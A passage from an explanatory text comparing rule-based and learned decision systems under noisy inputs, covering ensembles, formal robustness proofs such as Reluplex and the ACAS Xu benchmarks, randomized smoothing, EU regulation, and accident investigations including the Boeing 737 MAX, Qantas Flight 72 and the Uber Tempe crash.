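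These wide ranges occurred only when the network described each sound by a combination of 26 outputs. Shavlik and colleagues suspected that training was getting stuck in poor solutions with this coding. With one output per category, and on all their other datasets, accuracy varied little between random starts. They did not report how often the networks disagreed on individual cases.

Training can also produce any one of several equally accurate functions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The two weighted sums of five temperature readings described earlier are an example. One gives each reading a weight of 0.2, and the other uses weights of 3, −2, 0, 0 and 0. They agree on perfect readings, but for a patient at 38.1 °C they reach opposite decisions on more than four in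 ten sets of noisy readings.

Refitting a decision tree to the same records normally gives the same tree, because the standard algorithms don't use random starting weights. New records can change the tree considerably. The algorithm puts the most informative test at the top, then fits each lower branch to the cases that reach it. In medical records, for example, if temperature and heart rate are almost equally informative, a few extra patients can change which one comes first, and the algorithm then rebuilds everything below. The new tree may still make similar decisions, because different branches can divide the patients in nearly the same way.

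Revising a rule can change more decisions than retraining a network. The table is for the same ward, with the network's boundary assumed to be 37.96 °C after one training run and 38.03 °C after another.

| What changes | Patients per 10,000 with a different decision |
|---|---|
| Nothing (same reading, same rule or network) | 0 |
| A new reading, with the rule at 38.0 °C | 290 |
| A new set of five readings, with the rule applied to the average | 113 |
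| The network, after retraining (same reading) | 94 |
| The rule, raised from 38.0 to 38.16 °C (same reading) | 160 |

The rule's revision affects more patients than the network's retraining, but it is easier to check. A clinician can see in advance that the only change is that the alert will no longer sound for readings from 38.00 up to 38.16 °C. The same is true of this network, which has only one input. In a network with many inputs, retraining can change decisions in both directions and for combinations of values that nobody thought to test, so the ward would have to run both versions on a large set of stored cases to find the changes.

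### Whether noise tolerance costs repeatability

Deterministic inference gives no evidence that a system must lose precision to tolerate noise. It makes the system more repeatable by fixing only the order of addition, which normally affects the last digits of the scores, and it leaves the weights unchanged. None of these studies compared noise tolerance with and without deterministic inference, but there is no obvious reason for a difference. The measured drawbacks are added running time and greater use of computing power.

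A system that tolerates noise better is also more repeatable on repeated measurements. As long as fewer than half of the decisions are wrong, reducing the error rate $e$ also reduces $2e(1-e)$, the rate at which repeated decisions disagree. However, a more repeatable system does not necessarily make fewer errors. An alarm that never sounds is perfectly repeatable but misses every event it should detect.

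Ensembles, which combine the outputs of several separately trained networks, can also improve both precision and repeatability. Suppose five training runs produce the weights 3, −2, 0, 0 and 0, but each run shifts them to a different position among the five readings. Each network alone misses a 38.1 °C fever 44% of the time. Averaging the five weighted sums gives every reading a weight of 0.2 and reduces the misses to 13%. The weights of real networks rarely balance this evenly, and an ensemble can't remove an error that all its members share.

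With a single thermometer reading, an ensemble mainly reduces the variation in decisions from one training run to another. If separate training runs put the decision boundary at 38.0 °C on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 °C, two networks would decide differently for about 75 in 10,000 patients, and two ensembles of ten networks each would do so for about 24. The thermometer's error would still change decisions about as often as with a single network, and each decision would take ten times as much computation.

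Some methods make decisions less repeatable. If a system decides by adding random noise to copies of its input and taking a vote across the results, the same input can get different answers when the vote is close. Using the same random numbers each time makes the answer to a stored input repeatable, although that answer may still depend on which numbers the developer chose.

Variation between runs can also be useful. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* reports running a diagnostic system several times per case and keeping only the diagnoses on which the runs agreed closely. With three runs, the system kept 52% of the cases and was right on 97.5% of those. With ten runs, it kept 46% and was right on 99.6% of those. If every run were designed to give the same output, agreement would carry no information. A developer could make agreement informative again by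 using different random numbers for each run, and recording those numbers would make the whole set of runs repeatable.

Noise tolerance often makes a system less sensitive to small or brief real changes. If a temperature rises from 37.0 to 38.4 °C for eight minutes, the sixteen-reading average reaches only about 37.7 °C and the alarm does not sound. Body temperature seldom changes that fast, but the distance between two cars can.

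## Proofs and certificates for bounded input error

Experiments and repeated measurements cover only the inputs that somebody tried. A robustness proof covers every input within a stated distance of a given one. For an input $x_0$, a decision function $f$ and a bound $\delta$, it establishes that

$$f(x) = f(x_0) \quad \text{whenever } |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \delta \text{ for every input } i$$

The claim covers every error no larger than $\delta$, whether random, constant or chosen by an attacker, so it involves no probabilities. A single counterexample, meaning an input within the bound that changes the decision, disproves it.

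### Thresholds and trees

For a threshold rule, the proof compares the margin, which is the input's distance from the threshold, with the error bound. If a fever alarm goes off at 38.0 °C, a temperature reading of 37.5 °C has a margin of 0.5 °C, so no error of up to 0.3 °C can set off the alarm. At 37.8 °C the margin is only 0.2 °C, and a reading of 38.0 °C is a counterexample because it is within the error bound and sets off the alarm.

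For a weighted sum, the largest possible change is $\delta$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With five readings weighted 0.2 each, that is $\delta$. Averaging five readings more than halves a random error, but it gives no protection in the worst case, when all five errors have the same sign and size. With weights 3, −2, 0, 0 and 0, the worst case is $5\delta$.

Proving that a decision tree's output is robust requires checking which leaves (end points of the branches) the permitted inputs can reach. The fitted tree sounds the alarm if the temperature is at least 37.9 °C and the heart rate is at least 95 beats per minute. Suppose a patient has readings of 37.7 °C and 98 beats per minute, with possible errors of 0.3 °C and 5 beats. The temperature could then be anywhere from 37.4 to 38.0 °C, so the inputs can reach both the alarm leaf and the leaves that give no alarm, and the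 decision is not robust. If the thermometer's error is at most 0.1 °C, the temperature stays below 37.9 °C and no permitted input reaches the alarm leaf, which proves the decision robust.

The work of verifying a single decision tree grows only with its number of leaves. A forest is harder to verify because its vote depends on the combination of leaves, one from each tree, that an input reaches. A hundred trees with ten leaves each have $10^{100}$ combinations, although no input can reach most of them.

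### Bounds and case splits in a network

Many networks use units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, explain their verification method on a network with one input and two such units:

$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

(The paper describes the output as identical to the input, which is true only for inputs of zero or more. For negative inputs, the network removes the minus sign.)

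Suppose a developer wants to prove that $y$ stays below 1.5 for every $x$ between −1 and 1. The quickest method computes the range of possible values at each layer of the network. Each of the two units outputs a value between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it doesn't account for the two units never being positive together.

Splitting the problem into cases solves this. If $x$ is positive, the second unit is zero and $y$ is at most 1. If $x$ is negative, the first unit is zero and $y$ is again at most 1. But $n$ units can require $2^n$ cases, which for 300 units is about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

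Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. For $x$ between −1 and 1, $\max(0, x)$ is at most $(x + 1)/2$, and $\max(0, -x)$ is at most $(1 - x)/2$. Adding these two straight-line bounds cancels $x$ and gives the exact maximum, 1. The most successful current verifiers calculate bounds like these for the whole network and split into cases only where the bounds are still too loose.

Reluplex (2017) instead searches for a counterexample by constraint solving. It treats each unit's input and output as separate variables that may temporarily be inconsistent, then fixes the inconsistencies one at a time. For example, the task might be to find an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output of at least 0.5. The program starts with every value at zero and raises the output to 0.5. To make the sums match, it raises the first unit's output to 0.5, then that unit's input, and finally the network's input.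 The second unit now receives −0.5 and correctly returns zero, so the search ends.

Reluplex splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. If every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists, so the property holds. Splitting about a tenth of the units often tightened the bounds enough that the others did not need splitting.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones, originally looked up its turning instructions in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is large for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers found that 45 small networks could replace the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. It returns a score for each of five instructions: "clear of conflict", and a weak and a strong turn to each side. The system then issues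 the instruction with the lowest score.

Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even that many tests cannot rule out a wrong instruction, because the network also produces outputs for inputs between the tested points. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote down ten properties and tried to prove them.

| Property | Networks checked | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
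| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 unfinished |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples |
| If the other aircraft is straight ahead, the instruction is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | All proved |
| Six properties of particular regions, such as a strong right turn when an aircraft approaches closely from the left | 1 for each | 4 proofs, 1 counterexample, 1 unfinished |

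The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours in total. On eight simpler questions, the best general-purpose solver tested answered three within the four-hour limit, while Reluplex answered all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

These networks have since become a standard test in VNN-COMP, an annual contest for verification programs. In 2026, three of the 13 programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds each, producing 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Questions that once took hours or days now take at most two minutes, though the hardware is different and the set is slightly larger than the one from 2017, because it applies the first four properties to all 45 networks.

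Results on larger networks are mixed. The table shows how the overall winner, a program called α,β-CROWN, did on some of the contest's other tests.

| Networks | Adjustable values per network | Questions | Proofs | Counterexamples | Open or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of image | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
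| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Network size alone evidently doesn't determine how hard a question is. The time limit for questions about the largest network averaged 20 minutes each, and some involved changes to only a single pixel, which leaves few units undecided. The transformers are far smaller but contain more complicated functions than ReLUs. The proposers had also removed many easy questions from the sets used in the contest, so the shares in the table do not apply to an average image.

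Developers can train a network to make its robustness easier to prove, but this lowers its accuracy on clean inputs. Ladner and colleagues describe two networks of the same design that classify small colour images, one trained for errors of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 in every colour value, and the other for errors of up to 8. The first classified 83.5% of clean images correctly, and a verifier could also prove robustness for 66.0%. For the second, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions across six such networks, after 1,000 seconds on each, or about 35 days of computing in total.

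### Errors in the verifiers

A proof can be wrong if the program that produces it has errors. One set of questions in the contest contains deliberately hidden counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN gave one wrong result on it. Across the main contest, the program NeuralSAT returned 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

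Wrong proofs are harder to catch than wrong counterexamples, since anyone can check a counterexample by running the network. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the winner. The contest accepted them because nobody produced a counterexample. But the people who proposed the questions had already removed any for which they found a counterexample, so this test was unlikely to expose false proofs. Ladner and colleagues want future contests to require proofs that a separate program can check.

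Rounding is a further difficulty because many verifiers reason about exact numbers, while the network runs on a chip that rounds. In the 2026 contest, a counterexample could overturn another program's proof only if it also worked exactly in one fixed software set-up. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this rule makes borderline results reproducible but still dependent on the set-up. A developer can avoid most borderline cases by requiring a small extra margin in the property.

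### Certificates from a vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing gives certificates for networks that are too large for these proofs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an input, classify each copy and take the most frequent answer. Suppose there are two classes and a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, more than half, gets the answer A. The majority then stays with A for any change to the input whose length is less than

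$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here length means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function used for the fever alarm. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a 90% majority, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$.

The formula comes from asking how many votes a change of length $d$ could cost. Changing the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The worst possible classifier for that move has a flat boundary at right angles to it, and its share of A falls to

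$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half as long as $d$ is less than $R$. A threshold rule is such a classifier, so for the fever alarm the formula gives the margin. At a reading of 38.1 °C with $\sigma = 0.2$ °C, 69% of the copies trigger the alarm, and $R$ is $0.2 \times 0.5$, or 0.1 °C.

For a network, the developer has to estimate $p$ from a sample. If 90 of 100 copies agree and the developer wants 99.9% confidence, the safe estimate of $p$ is about 78%, and the radius shrinks to 0.38. If 90,000 of 100,000 agree, the radius is 0.63. Each certificate can therefore require 100,000 evaluations of the network. The network also has to recognise noisy copies, which normally means training it with noise and accepting some loss of accuracy on clean inputs.

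The certified changes are much smaller than the noise in the copies. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a radius of 0.64 spread evenly over them allows each value to change by about 3 brightness levels out of 255. The added noise has a typical length of 28, more than 40 times the radius. The radius is smaller because the certificate also covers errors in the most damaging direction.

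On ImageNet, a large standard set of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of the test images at a radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised this to 71% by putting a network that removes noise in front of an ordinary classifier. Only the noise-removing network needed training on noisy images. The method still requires many evaluations, which makes it hard to use in a car that must decide within a fraction of a second.

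### Guarantees about averages and about new places

Smoothing gives a guarantee for each input. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, instead estimate a limit on a network's average error over a whole dataset. Their measure is the smallest $\theta$ for which

$$P(\mathrm{MSE}_\epsilon \le \theta) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $\mathrm{MSE}_\epsilon$ is the mean squared error after adding Gaussian noise to the inputs. They estimate it by adding noise repeatedly, and with $\alpha = 0.05$, the error should stay within the limit 95% of the time. The method uses only inputs and outputs, so a developer could apply it equally to a handwritten rule, and it would allow a fair comparison of the two under the same noise.

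A model can have a low average error and still be dangerously wrong in one case. Suppose it predicts the temperatures of 1,000 patients, gets 999 exactly right and is wrong by 3 °C for the last one. Its mean squared error is 0.009, so it would satisfy a limit of 0.01. Mean squared error also depends on the dataset. Two of the five datasets that Levene and Harris used contain only 31 values each, and they tested the networks for those two on the training data, so the results are weak evidence about new cases.

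A guarantee is more useful to a robot if it covers places the robot has never seen. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) use a trained network to draw boxes around obstacles, then enlarge every box by a fixed amount. To find that amount, they calculate how much larger the boxes must be in each of about 400 rooms with known obstacles to cover every obstacle from all the positions they sample. They then choose an amount that is enough for nearly all the rooms. For example, to be 99% confident that at most one new room in ten will have an uncovered obstacle, they would sort the 400 amounts from smallest to largest and take about the 374th.

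Requiring full coverage from every sampled position is important in closed loop because larger boxes change the robot's route, and so the angles from which it sees the obstacles. Dixit and colleagues compared their method with one that only limits the average error over positions. In 100 new simulated rooms, their method kept the share of rooms with a missed obstacle within the chosen limit, while the other method exceeded the limit at every setting.

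If the planner is safe whenever the boxes cover the obstacles, the same limit applies to collisions. The guarantee assumes that only the robot moves and that new rooms resemble the 400 in the same statistical sense. A warehouse with people walking through it violates both assumptions if the calibration rooms contained only chairs.

### Large errors, gaps and wrong rules

A normally distributed error has no upper limit, so someone has to choose the bound used in a robustness proof. The ward's thermometer has a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, so about 13% of its errors exceed 0.3 °C. Only 0.27% exceed 0.6 °C, but that is still about four readings a day for each patient if the thermometer takes one a minute. The wider bound also leaves more decisions without a proof, since about 23% of the ward's readings lie within 0.6 °C of the threshold.

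The chance that at least one error exceeds its bound grows with the number of inputs. If a system has 100 inputs with independent normal errors, and each bound is set at three standard deviations, that chance is about 24%. The decision may well be right in those cases, but the proof does not apply to them.

A bound on small errors does not cover missing readings. If software replaces a missing reading with 36.8 °C for a patient whose temperature is 38.5 °C, the error is 1.7 °C, far beyond either bound. A developer can cover missing readings in a proof by allowing them to take any plausible value, for example from 30 to 43 °C. Suppose four readings are 37.5 °C, with errors of up to 0.3 °C, and the fifth is missing. A three-of-five vote provably does not trigger an alarm, because at most one reading can reach 38.0 °C. An alarm based on the average could still sound, since a fifth reading of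 43 °C would raise the average to 38.6 °C.

A robustness proof also doesn't show that the decision is right. If a programmer types 83.0 instead of 38.0 as the fever threshold, the alarm never sounds, yet its decisions are robust because every plausible reading is at least 40 °C below the threshold.

Some of the ACAS Xu properties avoid this weakness because they state what the system should do in a given situation, such as never reporting "clear of conflict" when an aircraft is straight ahead. But people write these properties and can make mistakes in them, just as they can in rules. The 35 counterexamples in the 2017 results were acceptable behaviour, because the property did not account for the networks' tendency to repeat their previous instruction even when the other aircraft is far away. Even a correct property applies only to the positions that the sensors report. If a sensor places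 an aircraft on the left when it is straight ahead, the network can satisfy every property and still give the wrong instruction.

### What European regulators ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It sets no numerical limit and does not require a formal proof. An amending law postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

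The Act's introduction excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A hospital could therefore have two fever alarms that make identical decisions, one using a neural network and the other a handwritten threshold, and Article 15 would apply only to the first, though medical-device law can apply to both.

For aircraft, the AI Act leaves the detailed requirements to aviation law. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in 2024, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on more detailed specifications. In the 2024 guidance, the agency asks developers to verify that a trained model is stable under small input changes and robust in adverse conditions, throughout the range of situations it is meant for. The agency treats formal methods as one possible source of evidence.

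The manufacturer Collins Aerospace supplied VNN-COMP with a test of this kind, using networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Some questions are about whether the estimate stays within limits when up to 16 inputs change by up to 40%. Seven programs settled all 62 questions in 2026, and 17 of the answers were counterexamples.

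## Deployed systems and accident investigations

Accident investigators can trace a real fault from the sensor to the decision and the resulting harm. They sometimes find kinds of bad input that nobody had thought to simulate, but their reports can't show whether rule-based or learned systems fail more often. Investigators study accidents and seldom count the journeys on which the same software handled a bad reading correctly. The two kinds of system also do different jobs. Rule-based systems have controlled airliners for decades, while learned systems mostly recognise objects or rank patients by risk, so differences in their accident numbers would largely reflect differences in their jobs.

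### A biased sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS does this when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, gets too high. (Beyond a certain angle the wing stalls, which means that it loses much of its lift.)

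The angle of attack was not too high on the Lion Air flight. *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash* (Keneally, 2019) reports that the left sensor, a replacement fitted the day before, had an undetected bias of 21 degrees. With that bias, a true angle of 2 degrees appears as 23. Investigators found that the replacement had not been properly calibrated and that MCAS relied too heavily on a single sensor, according to *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (Los Angeles Times, 2019).

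Five months later, a similar malfunction brought down another 737 MAX in Ethiopia and killed 157 people, as HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* reports. Regulators then grounded the model.

The sensor produced the bad value, which became dangerous because MCAS acted on it without comparing it with the reading from the aircraft's second sensor. The rule did what its programmers intended for a high angle of attack. A network that had learned to lower the nose at high angles would have done the same with this single input, because nothing in the input distinguished a biased reading of 23 from an accurate one. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives notes that one falsely high reading could also trigger alerts about disagreement between the two sides' instruments, so the aircraft was able to compare its two sides.

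Boeing later changed the logic so that MCAS turns on only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter with the control column. The first change adds redundancy, and the other two limit the harm if a bad value still gets through, for example because both sensors have the same fault.

Comparing two sensors can reveal a fault but not which sensor is faulty, so after a disagreement the pilots have to fly without MCAS. With three readings of 23, 2 and 2 degrees, a program could use the median and continue operating. Other instruments can also help identify the faulty sensor. With the wings level and little vertical wind, the angle of attack is roughly the nose's angle above the horizon minus the angle of climb. If the nose points up by 8 degrees and the aircraft climbs at 6, a reading of 23 cannot be right. A programmer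 could write this check, and a network with the same inputs could learn it if its training data included faulty sensors.

The designers had also relied on the pilots as a safeguard. Following official guidance, they assumed pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. Indonesian investigators concluded that the assumptions about the crew's response were wrong when MCAS kept activating (KNKT, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019, quoted in AirlineRatings, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). The designers had classed such a malfunction as "major", which is two steps below "catastrophic" and allows more frequent failures.

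### A spike filter on Qantas Flight 72

Unlike MCAS, the flight-control computers of the Airbus A330 had protection against a single bad source, and they failed in a much rarer way. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when the computers suddenly commanded the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone without a fastened seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

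The ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, traced both events to false angle-of-attack values from one of the aircraft's three data units. The computers compared the three values and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed greatly from the others, the computers ignored the current values and used an earlier one for 1.2 seconds. This removed single spikes, but according to FlightGlobal, the computers accepted another spike as valid if it arrived just after the 1.2 seconds ended.

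The spikes before both pitch-downs showed an angle of 50.6 degrees, while normal values were around 2. Averaging a spike with a normal value would give about 26 degrees, far too high for safe flight. The flight recorder registered dozens of spikes, but only two led to a pitch-down, so the filter worked most of the time. The recorder stored one value per second, although the unit sent 16, so investigators could not reconstruct the exact pattern.

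A median of the three values would have prevented the false command. If only one source is wrong, the median lies between the two correct values or equals one of them, whatever the size or timing of the error. In normal flight, if errors are independent and normally distributed, the median of three readings is also slightly more precise than the average of two. Its standard deviation is 0.67 times that of a single reading, compared with 0.71 for the average. The designers may have had other reasons for choosing the average, such as differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. The autopilot, which ran on another computer on the same aircraft, did use the median of the three units in one channel, while a second channel used the first unit alone. The autopilot disconnected when the two channels' results diverged, about two minutes before the first pitch-down.

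The angle-of-attack sensor worked correctly, but the data unit sometimes labelled values of other quantities as angle of attack and marked them as valid. The ATSB could not establish what triggered the fault, and extensive tests of the unit found nothing wrong. The same unit had behaved similarly in 2006, when technicians also found no fault and returned the aircraft to service.

Airbus developed the flight-control system in 1991 and 1992 with peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations, none of which exposed the flaw. The fault in the data units occurred only three times in over 128 million hours of operation. It affected an aircraft's flight path once in over 28 million flight hours, which was within the certification limit for an event of this severity. More testing under normal conditions would therefore hardly have helped, and a network trained on ordinary flight data would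 almost certainly never have encountered such a pattern of spikes. Formal verification might have found the flaw, since it would have covered every possible spacing of the spikes, but only if someone had first specified that no sequence of values from one unit may cause a nose-down command.

The redundancy was adequate, but the data unit was faulty, and so was the rule meant to contain such faults. Airbus changed the rule. According to ATSB (2011), the new version still averages the first two values but no longer holds an old one for 1.2 seconds. It checks the three sources more thoroughly, monitors each for oscillation, and rejects a source for the rest of the flight if it detects a problem, even if the source later recovers. Until the new software was ready, pilots had instructions to switch off any unit that showed the fault. The first instructions came out eight days after the accident,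 which was possible because people could read the logic and see which input to remove.

An earlier incident shows that rules for handling faults can fail in other ways. In 2005, a Boeing 777 flying northwest of Perth pitched up without a command. Two accelerometers in its data unit had failed, and a software design error caused the unit to treat the output of one of them as valid.

### Changing labels in the Uber crash

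On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car used laser, radar and camera data to label each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or unknown object. Explicit rules then predicted the object's movement and decided how the car should react. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, does not describe the classifier's design but says that the development of such systems relies on machine learning, so the labels probably came from a learned component.

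The car reported no sensor failure, and it detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The table shows what happened to that information.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
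| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, collision imminent |

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a rule discarded the object's earlier positions each time its label changed, so the software could not tell that the object was moving sideways. The software usually predicted that a newly labelled object would stay where it was. If the label lasted a moment longer, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, but neither prediction put the woman in front of the car.

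A correct label would have helped, but the software was not designed to expect pedestrians away from a crossing. It could predict that a person would walk across the road only if it had continuously labelled them a pedestrian and measured a sideways speed. The object's positions showed it moving steadily towards the car's lane. A simple rule that extended this movement in a straight line, as the PDM-Closed planner does, would have revealed the danger without a label.

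The most serious fault was therefore in the connection between the classifier and the prediction rule. Labels that change several times within seconds are a normal classifier error, but the prediction rule worked only if the label stayed the same. When the label kept changing, the rule could not determine how the object was moving.

Another rule then delayed the reaction. When avoiding a collision required hard braking, the software suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. Uber had introduced the delay because false alarms would otherwise have made the car brake hard unnecessarily. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, as it did 0.2 seconds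 before the impact.

The logged speeds suggest that the wrong predictions mattered more than the delay, although the delay attracted much attention. When suppression began, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact. Its software limited braking to 7 m/s² and required it to build up over about 1.4 seconds. Braking at once within these limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. The car needed about 42 m to stop completely, so it would have had to start braking a little over two seconds before the impact. By then it had been tracking the woman for more than three seconds.

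Uber later removed the suppression, allowed emergency braking to reduce the force of an unavoidable collision, and let the braking build up four times as fast. With that last change, braking 1.2 seconds before the impact would have reduced the speed to a little over 20 mph. The new software also keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes and accounts for pedestrians away from crossings. When Uber ran it on the sensor data from the crash, it labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking with more than 4 seconds left. Uber ran this simulation itself, and because the software contained other changes, the result doesn't show how much each correction contributed.

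Volvo had also fitted the car with automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's when they conflicted. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfectly working sensors, so these figures are a best case, but an independent test with a dummy pushing a bicycle also ended in either no collision or a much slower one. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's system on.

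The remaining safeguard was the operator, who had been streaming a television programme on her phone. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid or soften the collision if she had been watching the road. Uber knew that people sometimes crossed between junctions and trained its operators for this, but it had not prepared the car's software for it. The company was therefore relying on a person to cover a gap in the software's rules.

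### Whether a score's inputs arrive in time

Hospitals have used explicit scores for decades, usually with a doctor or nurse collecting the inputs. For a computer to calculate the score, someone has to enter the inputs in a form it can read, and early enough to affect treatment. Perry, Hossain and Taylor (2018), in *Assessment of the Feasibility of automated, real-time clinical decision support*, checked how often this happened for two scores in five American emergency departments. CURB-65 estimates the severity of pneumonia, and HEART estimates the risk to patients with chest pain.

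The table shows how many of the 145 CURB-65 charts and 143 HEART charts had each input in a structured field (one reserved for that kind of value), and how long after arrival the input typically appeared. Half of the CURB-65 patients had left within 280 minutes of arrival, and half of the HEART patients within 248 minutes.

| Score | Input | In a structured field | Median time of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
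| CURB-65 | Confusion | 97% | 383 minutes |
| CURB-65 | Blood urea | 81% | 88 minutes |
| CURB-65 | Breathing rate | 100% | 7 minutes |
| CURB-65 | Blood pressure | 99% | 7 minutes |
| CURB-65 | Age | 100% | 9 minutes |
| HEART | Patient's history | 90% | 348 minutes |
| HEART | Electrocardiogram | 46% | 354 minutes |
| HEART | Age | 100% | 10 minutes |
| HEART | Risk factors | 89% | 342 minutes |
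| HEART | Troponin, a sign of heart damage | 84% | 88 minutes |

All the inputs were available before the patient left in only 21% of the CURB-65 charts and 11% of the HEART charts. (These figures match the paper's abstract and results table, but its discussion swaps them.) Perry and colleagues also report that 26.8% of the CURB-65 charts and 67.8% of the HEART charts had every input in a structured field at any time. These totals are inconsistent with the figures for the individual inputs, which imply that at least 77% of the CURB-65 charts and at most 46% of the HEART charts were complete.

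Unlike in the tests by Ravuri and colleagues, the laboratory results in these records usually arrived in time, but the doctors' own observations came late. Doctors often write their notes after the patient has left. A patient's confusion is obvious at the bedside, but that information typically became available to a computer more than six hours after the patient arrived.

A program can show how much a missing value could change a score. Suppose a 70-year-old with pneumonia has high urea and is confused, but the field for confusion is still blank. Age, urea and confusion each count one point, so the correct CURB-65 score is 3, which usually means severe pneumonia. If the program counts the blank as "not confused", the score is 2. It would be safer to show the range, 2 to 3, and ask for the missing answer. For a 30-year-old with the same blank field and no other points, the range would be 0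 to 1, and the risk is low either way.

Some information is available much earlier as free text. Almost every HEART chart mentioned the electrocardiogram this way, typically within seven minutes of the patient's arrival. A program that reads text could use these mentions if they included the interpretation that the score requires. Perry and colleagues also cite a review of 168 clinical rules, which found that a computer could calculate only 26 from objective, structured data, and 43 with the addition of text search and language processing.

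The study covers two scores in one hospital group in 2015, and doctors there may not have been using either. Records designed around a particular score could be much more complete.

### Learned warnings against an early warning score

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) is a set of rules that British hospitals use to detect patients who are getting worse. A nurse measures vital signs such as blood pressure and breathing rate, and each abnormal value adds points, up to 20. *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score* (Watson, Boulitsakis Logothetis and colleagues, 2024) compared it with learned models on 174,393 emergency admissions to one hospital in Salford. The models had to predict which patients would die or need critical care within 24 hours, as about 5% did. The researchers trained them on the earlier two thirds of the records and tested them on the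 rest.

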